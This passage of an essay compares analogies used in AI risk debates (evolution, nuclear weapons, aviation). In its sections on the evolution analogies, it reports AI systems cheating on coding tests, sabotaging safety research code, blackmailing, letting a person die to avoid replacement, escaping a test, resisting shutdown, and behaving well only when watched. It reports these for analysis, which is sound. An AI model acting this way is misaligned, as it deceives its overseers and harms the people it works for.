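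A third reply is that speakers can present an analogy together with its rivals. This seems the most promising, because comparing the chimpanzee with the golden retriever leads to a better question than either animal does alone, which is whether training an AI is more like breeding an animal or raising one. The two animals differ partly because people bred dogs for their temperament over thousands of years, whereas the owner of a chimpanzee can only try to raise it well. Developers keep the models that behave well and discard the others, which supports the dog analogy. But unlike dog breeders, they have to worry that a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being watched.

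Both analogies in a debate can be misleading. In debates about whether to publish AI models that people could misuse, one side treats AI as an open science, where researchers should share their findings. The other compares it to computer security, where disclosing a flaw usually helps defenders fix it. Maas thinks both comparisons may mislead, because the weaknesses that AI exploits are often in society and can be much harder to fix than software. Someone who heard only these two analogies could think she had considered both sides and still miss the main problem.

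### What a correlation can show

Barnett suspects that people adopt the position first and the analogy second. A correlation between the two would be equally compatible with the opposite order or with a common cause.

Suppose a survey covers 100 safety researchers and 100 engineers. Of the safety researchers, 80 use the species analogy and 80 are worried about AI. Of the engineers, 20 use it and 20 are worried. Within each profession, people who use the analogy are no more likely to be worried than people who don't. But across both groups, 68% of those who use the analogy are worried, compared with 32% of those who don't. In this example, the experts learned both the analogy and the worry from their profession, and neither caused the other.

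A correlation between the analogies experts use and the positions they hold can suggest which premise to ask an expert about, such as whether an AI's goals come from its designers or emerge in training. A weak correlation can count against the claim that an analogy determines an expert's position. For example, LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about AI risk, although all three use the brain analogy.

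The trial by Hou and colleagues offers slight evidence that people's beliefs about AI can affect how they describe it. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words before and after the reading. Those who read the warnings about catastrophic risks used more human-like language afterwards, while reading about AI in human-like terms made little or no difference compared with reading the plain version. The evidence for the increase after the warnings is weak, with a Bayes factor of about 2.7. Hou and colleagues also did not change the wording of the warnings, so these participants may just have picked up the language they had read.

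## The evolution analogies

People appeal to evolution in two arguments about AI. The *training analogy* compares natural selection to training an AI model. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but many of their descendants use contraception, so an AI trained for one goal may pursue another. The *species analogy* compares AI to humans, and humans to other animals. Humans displaced many less intelligent species, so a more intelligent AI might displace humans.

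A person can accept one analogy and reject the other. A model might acquire the wrong goals but be too weak to displace anyone, or it might take over while pursuing the goal its developers gave it.

### From natural selection to training

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the training analogy for many years. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he points out that nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly how well a person's genes spread through children and other relatives. He and Nate Soares gave the analogy a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case runs roughly like this:

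1. Natural selection and gradient descent both keep whatever works, without anyone designing the result. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a model. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score.)
2. Natural selection didn't give humans a desire to spread their genes. It gave them desires for things that used to go along with spreading genes, such as sweet food and sex.
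3. Humans later invented junk food and contraception, which satisfy those desires without spreading genes.
4. Training will also give an AI drives that match its developers' aims only under the conditions of training.
5. A superintelligent AI will have far more options than it had in training, so a small mismatch will become a large one.
6. Hardly any of the things it might then want would leave room for humans.

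The comparison with evolution supports the fourth and fifth steps. The last step needs a separate argument, because the history of contraception doesn't show that strange desires are usually deadly to others.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels to explain the second step. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive and breed would need to understand winter, hunger and mating. An urge to hide nuts requires a much simpler brain, so it evolved first. They think chatbots acquired an urge to flatter people in a similar way. Training often rewarded flattery, and the training data didn't distinguish between helping people and getting them to say they had been helped.

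| Evolution (source) | AI (target) |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Genes | The model's parameters |
| Success at spreading genes | Score in training |
| Life in prehistoric Africa | Training data and tasks |
| Desires for sweet food and sex | The drives that the model acquires |
| Modern technology | New options open to a more capable AI |
| Junk food and contraception | *Actions that satisfy those drives and defeat the developers' aims* |

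Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), added a claim about timing, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects some AI to become good at many unfamiliar tasks at once, much as humans became able to land on the moon without having evolved to build rockets. He expects the AI's good behaviour to stop carrying over to new situations at that point. He argues that an AI can learn the same general lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, but that nothing comparable moves its goals towards what people want.

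He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The company concludes that the AI will accept being switched off. When the AI becomes much more capable, it works out that it can't achieve anything while switched off, and the training fails.

### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects comparing genes to a model's parameters. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argues that natural selection affects a person's values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain that can learn and that finds some things rewarding. The values she develops then depend on her experiences. Gradient descent adjusts a model's network directly, much as learning adjusts a brain, so Pope thinks the way one person grows up is a closer analogy for training than evolution is.

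There is also more evidence about how people learn as they grow up than about how they evolved. Humans evolved only once, under conditions that nobody knows in detail, whereas researchers can study billions of people who are learning now. Pope thinks natural selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness. No prehistoric human had the concept, so selection couldn't favour those who cared about it slightly more. A language model, by contrast, reads about kindness and honesty throughout its training.

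But prehistoric people knew what grandchildren were. A single overriding desire for grandchildren would have matched genetic fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does, and natural selection didn't produce that desire either.

Pope's source supports a milder conclusion but doesn't guarantee safety. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably wouldn't get rid of them if she became immensely powerful. But most people would refuse to press a button that gave them maximum pleasure and killed a relative, so people don't maximise the rewards that shaped them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is more optimistic, and argues that a person raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably come to agree. That may be true, but children are born with social instincts that help them absorb their neighbours' values, whereas a model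 has only what it picks up from human writing and later training.

### Why humans pulled ahead

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope offers an explanation of the human leap that wouldn't apply to AI. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, then over a generation of 20 years it makes about

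2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments.

Natural selection changes a species' genes once per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, humans advanced so quickly because evolution had preserved almost nothing that earlier generations learned.

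AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. To repeat the human leap for the same reasons, Pope says, they would have to build a learning process inside another one, leave human aims out of its objective, give it billions of times more resources than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares worrying about this to studying a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, which would teach other carmakers nothing. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Pope claims only that human history supports neither the optimists nor the pessimists.

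Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, replies that humans pass ideas on but also judge which ones make sense and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. At the time, Byrnes thought public AI models could hardly do the same, except in fields where a computer can check the answers. He expected some future AI to manage it in any field, including economics and philosophy.

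Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor source for an analogy, and replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev, who wants people to spread their genes, designs the human brain, including its drives, 100,000 years ago. She tests her design in Africa, leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people drinking Coca-Cola, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes in video games. Ev corresponds to the developers, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to training. So Byrnes ends up with a warning even with Pope's mapping, though a weaker one than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because he concludes only that the developers will be surprised, and some surprises are harmless.

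### Correcting mistakes

Ev didn't check on humans for 100,000 years, and natural selection involves no checking at all. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data, test the model and retrain it when it misbehaves. For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing them to a dog breeder or farmer instead of to natural selection.

Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment. The company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist, and that once it could kill everyone, the methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a lot of room between those two levels of capability. Nobody could easily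 shut down Microsoft, they say, but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to spend time in that middle range, where people could still notice problems and fix them.

This is the most serious disanalogy between evolution and training, but it only helps with faults that people can detect. When a 2025 update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, users complained and OpenAI withdrew it within days. If a model behaved well because it had noticed it was being tested, nobody would have a reason to complain. Byrnes also doubts that tests before release can show what an AI will want after years of learning on its own. He thinks supervising it as it works would help more, if people can keep up with what it learns.

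### Did humans fail at evolution's goal?

Some critics reject the claim that humans turned out badly by the standard of evolutionary fitness. Cannell estimates in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He says that if the mismatch between fitness and human desires were disastrous, intelligent species should tend to die out, and that there is no sign of any that did.

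Commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, rather than favouring large populations. A gene that slightly helps its carriers but slightly harms the species will spread even if the species eventually dies out. By that standard, people who could have ten children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), argues that fitness was never evolution's goal. Suppose a breeder likes pale moths and lets mostly pale ones reproduce. In Sotala's example, each copy of the gene for pale colouring leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark colouring leaves 32.5. Those numbers are the genes' fitness, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but the breeder's goal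 is pale moths rather than fitness.

Natural selection similarly favoured particular traits, such as caring for one's children, and most people still have them. Foragers have long had smaller families than farmers, and people limited their numbers by infanticide and neglect before modern contraception, so contraception didn't suddenly break a link between sex and large families. Sotala concludes that evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was trained on.

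In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares accepts that people care about children, but asks whether they would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes as efficiently as possible. Almost nobody would, so people clearly want something other than fitness. He also agrees that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because a powerful AI might decide that human wishes are just as incoherent and ignore them.

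Soares is right that people don't maximise fitness, but Sotala's objection shows that the analogy is incomplete. AI training involves the developers' aims, the score they use to measure success, and the drives the model acquires. Evolution has counterparts for the score and the drives but not for the aims, so it can illustrate how drives come to differ from a score, but not how a score fails to capture what somebody wanted.

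### Humans and other animals

The species analogy relies on a different part of history, the disappearance of many large animals as humans spread from Africa to other continents. The palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and his colleagues estimate that Africa lost about a fifth of its genera of large mammals, Eurasia about a third, and Australia and the Americas about 70% to 90%. Researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to climate change, since the American extinctions came near the end of the last ice age. The role of humans is clearer in New Zealand, where the giant flightless birds called moa died out within about two centuries of people's arrival.

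People wiped out the moa without hating them, by hunting them for food and burning their forests. The worried forecasters in the adversarial collaboration used the same sort of analogy. Soares also uses it when he points out that humans, with their machines, now far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight of cargo they can carry.

A common explanation for Africa's lower losses is that its animals evolved alongside humans and had time to become wary of them. If that is right, the analogy suggests that gradual progress in AI would be much safer than a sudden leap. Cattle, meanwhile, outweigh humanity in total body mass because people breed them for food, so a species can be very numerous under a more intelligent one and still have no say in how it lives.

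The main disanalogy is that the moa didn't build or select the humans. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich say that aliens might well be selfish and hungry for power, because natural selection would have shaped them too. Optimists think AI can avoid these traits, since people design it and decide which models to keep. Pessimists reply that competition between companies and armies could have similar results to natural selection, by favouring AI agents that gain power. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry finds this unconvincing for today's models. A moth's deceptive markings help its genes spread, but whether a deployed chatbot deceives someone has no effect on its future copies. Commercial pressure could weaken this disanalogy, though. If customers prefer a model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to train the next one the same way.

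### What each analogy predicts

Testing an analogy fairly requires saying in advance what would count against it.

| Source | What to expect from AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Drives that fit the developers' aims in training but depart from them in new situations, in ways that are hard to foresee | Models reliably keep to the intended aims in unfamiliar situations |
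| Natural selection, with a sharp left turn | Safety training fails once models become capable enough | Models pass a stated level of capability and the safety training still works |
| Learning within a lifetime | Values that resemble what training rewarded, including its mistakes | Values with no recognisable connection to the training |
| Humans and other animals | Humans lose control of AI that surpasses them | Humans keep control of AI that surpasses them |

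The species analogy implies almost nothing about current models' goals, so experiments on those goals can do little to confirm or refute it. The other analogies have implications for existing models. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence about trained models, even if poor, is now much better than evidence from evolution.

The failure that best matches the training analogy is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran skilfully past it to the end of the level. It had learned to pursue something that correlated with the coin, as humans evolved a taste for something that correlated with nutrition.

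*Reward hacking* is when a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, because the score didn't capture their aims. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, regularly cheated on coding tasks in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as evidence for their theory, but contraception is a poor analogy for it, since people who use contraception score badly on fitness, while a model that cheats on its tests scores well. Pope's source fits better. If pleasure is the reward, then eating junk food gets the reward without the nutrition. Byrnes thinks human culture tends to drift in this direction, towards things that trigger people's innate drives more and more directly.

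### Misbehaviour that spreads

The most surprising results concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. A version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in some models. Other researchers, surveyed before the results came out, found them highly surprising, which fits the expectation that trained drives will be hard to foresee.

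However, the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have responded to what the code implied about whoever wrote it, which the story of squirrels and nuts gives no reason to expect.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar later in 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. It tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time when asked to work on it. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

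Someone who compares training to a child's upbringing will find this less strange, since a child can learn to bluff at cards without becoming a liar. But a simpler explanation needs neither analogy. A language model has learned from human writing how different kinds of people behave. If training rewards it for acting like a dishonest programmer, it may come to imitate a dishonest person in other situations too.

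### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares list further incidents as evidence that AI models have alien drives. In tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to avoid being replaced. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and some chatbots drew their users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human and that human drives explain it better than alien ones. They add that such behaviour is rare.

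Imitation of people explains a chatbot's antisemitism well. But people have behaved in nearly every way at some time, so the theory that AIs have human drives is about as hard to refute as the theory that they have alien drives, which Barnett and colleagues call unfalsifiable. Being human-like also wouldn't make a powerful AI safe.

The rival explanations therefore overlap a great deal:

| Result | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Imitation of human writing | A badly chosen score |
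|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running past the coin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flattering users | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Insecure code leads to hostile answers | Only that something unexpected happens | Partly | Yes | No |
| Permission to cheat prevents wider misbehaviour | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These entries are judgements, and someone defending any column could argue for a few more. Still, none of the results supports natural selection over all its rivals. An experiment to distinguish between them would vary what the training data implied about the model's character while keeping the score the same. If imitation is the main cause, the model's later behaviour should match the character the data implied.

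The sharp left turn is harder to test, because Soares didn't say how capable an AI must be before it happens. He wrote in 2022 that if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, he might change his mind, but he could only hope to recognise those levels when he saw them. He also warned that a model's skill at answering moral questions would tell him little. AI has since advanced a great deal without a general collapse of safety training, which favours Pope, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't suggest that the training holds up well under new conditions. Soares can still say that the dangerous level lies ahead. He admitted that if he is right, sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, and he called this inconvenient.

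Pope did change his mind about how much to rely on analogies, including his own. He first estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how training shapes an AI's values came from human learning, 4% from evolution and 36% from other sources, such as economics and experiments on AI. In a later note to the 2022 essay, he said he had since learned more about deep learning and now gave much more weight to results from machine learning.

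## The nuclear analogies

Unlike natural selection, the development of nuclear weapons was a deliberate project that people could have paused, and some of the scientists involved saw the danger early. The comparison therefore appeals to people who hope humanity can still steer AI. Some cite a physicist's dismissal of atomic power as a warning against dismissing AI. Others use nuclear war to convey how bad an AI catastrophe could be, or treat the treaties and agencies that followed the bomb as models for AI policy.

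### Moonshine

In a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to the Times report quoted by Today in Science History. Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron that strikes an atom releases more neutrons, which strike more atoms.

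Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, uses the story against researchers who say that dangerous AI is impossible or centuries away. He writes that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert's denial. He says this doesn't prove that AI will end the world, but he thinks a convincing argument only has to show that the possibility is more than infinitesimal.

The few hours in Russell's version separate Rutherford's denial from Szilard's idea, and a working chain reaction took much longer. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms, and these used far more energy than they released, as UnHerd explains. He was right about that method. Szilard didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction, and his 1934 patent application relied partly on particles that nobody had found, so a physicist who heard the idea that year could reasonably have thought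 it would come to nothing. Scientists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938. The first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, more than nine years after Szilard's walk.

Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen* offers a better version of the argument because it explains why such denials go wrong. It discusses a similar reassurance, that a chain reaction in uranium would die out by itself. That was a fair reading of how natural uranium behaves, but engineers can change the conditions by slowing the neutrons or using a different isotope. Sandberg sees the same mistake in the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself, because people are working hard to make it more reliable. Readers can check this argument against what we know about AI, and it would be much weaker if nobody had any idea how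 to make AI more reliable.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a later part of the story in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their book. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the chain reaction on Szilard's behalf, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Fermi had wanted Szilard to publish the idea, but he eventually joined the effort to keep it secret. He remained sceptical almost until he ran the first reactor.

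Fermi changed his behaviour before he could see the danger, but not because of an analogy. Rabi changed his mind about how to respond to a 10% chance of disaster, without first persuading him that the chance was higher.

### Counting the false alarms

Hardly anyone would deny that confident experts are sometimes wrong. The moonshine story can't show how often, because Russell chose it for its ending.

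Suppose a listener is undecided between two views: that experts who call a technology impossible are wrong 1% of the time, or that they are wrong 20% of the time. Someone picks one past denial at random, and it turns out to have been mistaken. That result is 20 times as likely on the second view, so her confidence in it should rise from 50% to about 95%. But now suppose the speaker searched through 500 denials for a mistaken one. Even if only 1% are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is

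1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

He would almost certainly have had a story to tell on either view, so her confidence should stay at about 50%.

The same applies to stories about false alarms. The blogger algon33 reports in *the doomers were right* that LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee, and replies that many of the warnings people now mock were accurate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a longer list of alarms. The former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population by Palladium's estimate, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s. Palladium grants that people should judge each prediction on its own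 reasoning.

Some of these entries are doubtful. Palladium counts pollution as a false alarm because factories now filter their waste, but it also says most wealthy countries required this in the 1970s. A warning isn't a false alarm if it leads to a successful precaution. Szilard himself popularised the fear of "cobalt bombs", which would spread long-lasting radiation. Palladium considers it physically unrealistic that this radiation could have covered the whole globe, but nobody built such a bomb, so the fear was never tested. No list of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it.

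A fair test would include every warning and denial of a certain kind, chosen without looking at how they turned out. Neither Russell nor Palladium offers such a test. It would also have to separate whether a technology is possible from whether it will destroy civilisation. Nuclear technology would count against the sceptics who thought it impossible, and so far also against the people who expected the bomb to end civilisation.

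### Nuclear war as a measure

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed it as well as technology executives. The statement compares only the importance of these risks, so the objection that AI is software, unlike a bomb, doesn't refute it.

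Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, read more into the statement than it contains when they describe it as a claim that AI is as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war. Two threats can both deserve priority even when one is much more likely or much worse than the other, and the statement gives no probability for either threat.

The comparison also depends on what people think a nuclear war would do. Palladium argues that one could kill a hundred million people without ending civilisation. Many researchers would expect worse, but a reader who agrees with Palladium could accept that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons and still consider extinction very unlikely. Rinaldi (2026), in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*, reports that JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, calls AI a danger on the level of nuclear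 weapons, but it isn't clear whether Pritzker has extinction in mind.

Some critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that this talk caused the hype, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment in AI.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Hatz reviewed how scholars use nuclear history as a guide to governing AI. She searched three academic databases and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. These works fall into four areas.

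| Area | Nuclear history used | A lesson drawn for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | The years from fission to the first attempts at international control | Don't postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will buy time |
| International security | Deterrence, non-proliferation | Control advanced chips as governments control uranium |
| Institutions and treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arms control | Limit specific uses that inspectors can check |
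| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power stations | Make developers show that risks stay below a set level |

The most ambitious precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under it, countries would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body that controlled the raw materials. The plan failed, and several of the works offer explanations. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and each wanted to stop the weapons from spreading further.

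Hatz's main finding is that scholars can learn from the comparison even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It gives them concepts to work with. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, safety research can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Nuclear history also contains warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since international control of AI sounds less absurd when governments once seriously considered it for nuclear technology.

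This is a good reply to critics who reject the analogy as soon as they find a difference, but it goes a little too far. A warning from history still depends on a similarity, because whatever caused the failure has to be present again. The Baruch Plan is a useful warning only if China, say, would view an American plan for AI the way the Soviet Union viewed that one. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars discover that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI, but they usually discover this by looking at how AI works, which they could have done without the analogy.

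Her selection of works also favours the analogy. She left out works that discussed it without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. A scholar who looked at nuclear history, found nothing useful and wrote about something else wouldn't appear either. The review therefore shows what people can do with the analogy, but not how often it helps.

The 43 works sometimes differ on the lessons of nuclear history, including those about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord emphasises that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. Someone who wants to keep AI research secret and someone who wants to publish it could both find support in these works.

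### Differences, and electricity as a rival

Critics of the analogy repeatedly cite the same few differences. AI is a general-purpose technology with thousands of ordinary uses, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Software is hard to detect. Private companies build most AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Experts still dispute the risks of AI, while everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. These differences weaken some proposals much more than others, and the table gives a judgement on each proposal.

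| Difference | What it weakens most | What it largely leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many ordinary uses | A ban on the whole technology | Limits on particular military uses |
| Software is hard to detect | Inspections of AI models | Controls on the advanced chips that run them |
| Companies build it | Treaties that affect only governments | Licensing and inspection of companies at home |
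| Experts dispute the risks | A powerful new world agency | Technical preparation for a future agreement |

Even the chip comparison has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium. Anyone can copy a trained model once a company releases it, which has no nuclear equivalent. Still, Mauricio Baker, whose study is among Hatz's 43, thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to a level they have handled before if they focus on hardware and prepare early.

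In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, instead compare AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. Factory owners gained rather little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories around electric power decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace because organisations change slowly, and this would leave time to notice and correct problems. They are wary of non-proliferation because keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and they would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents.

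By contrast, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says the key difference between AI and nuclear technology is how fast AI spreads, and concludes that governance has to work at the speed of software. The two claims are compatible, because a model can be copied across the world in minutes even if a hospital takes ten years to reorganise around it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are mostly worried about how fast models can be copied, while people who compare it to electricity are mostly talking about how slowly institutions adopt them.

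Electricity is therefore a weak guide to existential risk. A dangerous model can cause harm before factories adopt it, and in the Hugging Face incident an OpenAI model caused damage after escaping from a test. The analogy would also fail if AI could reorganise factories itself, since electric motors could not. It is more useful for forecasting productivity, or for questioning the assumption that every powerful technology must be governed like a weapon.

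### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

The nuclear analogy has shaped proposals for AI policy. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", based on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because they would be destroyed in return. In their version, a country would hold back from trying to dominate the world with superintelligent AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The analogy is weaker on detection, because the rivals would have to notice the project in time, and training a more capable model may look much like training an ordinary one, whereas a missile launch is hard to miss.

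Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has for years suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA to oversee AI. The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023) reports that he did so in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, while warning of an existential risk. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he wrote in the Financial Times that July, calling for an international forum led by the United States. He named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and financial standards as models. Under his proposal, countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology.

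A rival may see an American-led forum as a way to preserve an American lead, which is the danger the Baruch case illustrates. The IAEA's main inspections check that countries without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian material into bombs. Altman could answer that the agency, founded in 1957, did this job while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, but its inspections did not stop that build-up. An AI agency that copied this arrangement might watch newcomers closely and leave the most advanced developers alone.

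Specialists in nuclear policy have mostly tried to correct the analogy rather than reject it. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. Rinaldi points out that non-proliferation never removed the threat of nuclear war. The United States did declassify information about its arsenal, and Rinaldi takes from this the more modest lesson that governments could at least reduce the uncertainty about who is building AI and what it can do. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) advises AI experts to settle definitions and begin technical work on verification now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts on verification. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than an international framework.

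António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, also suggested an agency like the IAEA for AI in 2023, but what the UN has built so far looks different. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page by the UN information centre UNRIC, lists an advisory body, two international agreements and a scientific panel, which warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The panel assesses evidence, so it is closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Demis Hassabis named as a model in 2023, than to a nuclear inspectorate.

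### Did it change anyone's mind?

None of these proposals comes with evidence that the nuclear analogy changed a decision-maker's view of AI risk. Altman was already calling the risk existential when he suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023. He has since added other governance models, but that could reflect criticism of the first one, a change of audience or ordinary diplomacy. The public record fits the idea that he wanted a template for managing a risk he already believed in.

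A template can still affect what happens. Someone who starts from the IAEA will think about inspections, while someone who starts from the Manhattan Project may want a government crash programme to build AI first. Critics of the arms race would consider that the worst possible lesson. Showing that an analogy changed a decision would require the kind of evidence Khong had for Vietnam, such as records of private discussions and of the options officials rejected. That evidence isn't public for the AI proposals of 2025 and 2026.

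Russell seems to doubt that comparisons will be enough. According to the description of The Diary Of CEO's December 2025 interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, he explains why only an AI catastrophe on a nuclear scale would wake people up. The history of the 1940s gives this view some support. Niels Bohr appealed unsuccessfully to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control before the bomb existed, and the United States proposed the Baruch Plan only after Hiroshima.

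## The aircraft analogies

Altman wants AI governance to imitate aviation safety rules, but others use aviation to argue that AI companies should stop. Four aviation comparisons are common.

| Comparison | Aviation (source) | AI (target) | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding | Passengers hear that half the plane's engineers give it a 10% chance of crashing | Humanity hears that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction | Don't board |
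| Turbojets | Engineers made jets safe as they developed them | Developers will make AI safe as they develop it | It is too early to worry |
| Certification | Regulators approve designs, and investigators study crashes | Regulators could approve models, and investigators could study incidents | AI can become as safe as flying |
| Flapping | Aircraft fly without copying how birds move | Machines can think without copying how brains work | AI needn't resemble a brain |

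### Would you board this plane?

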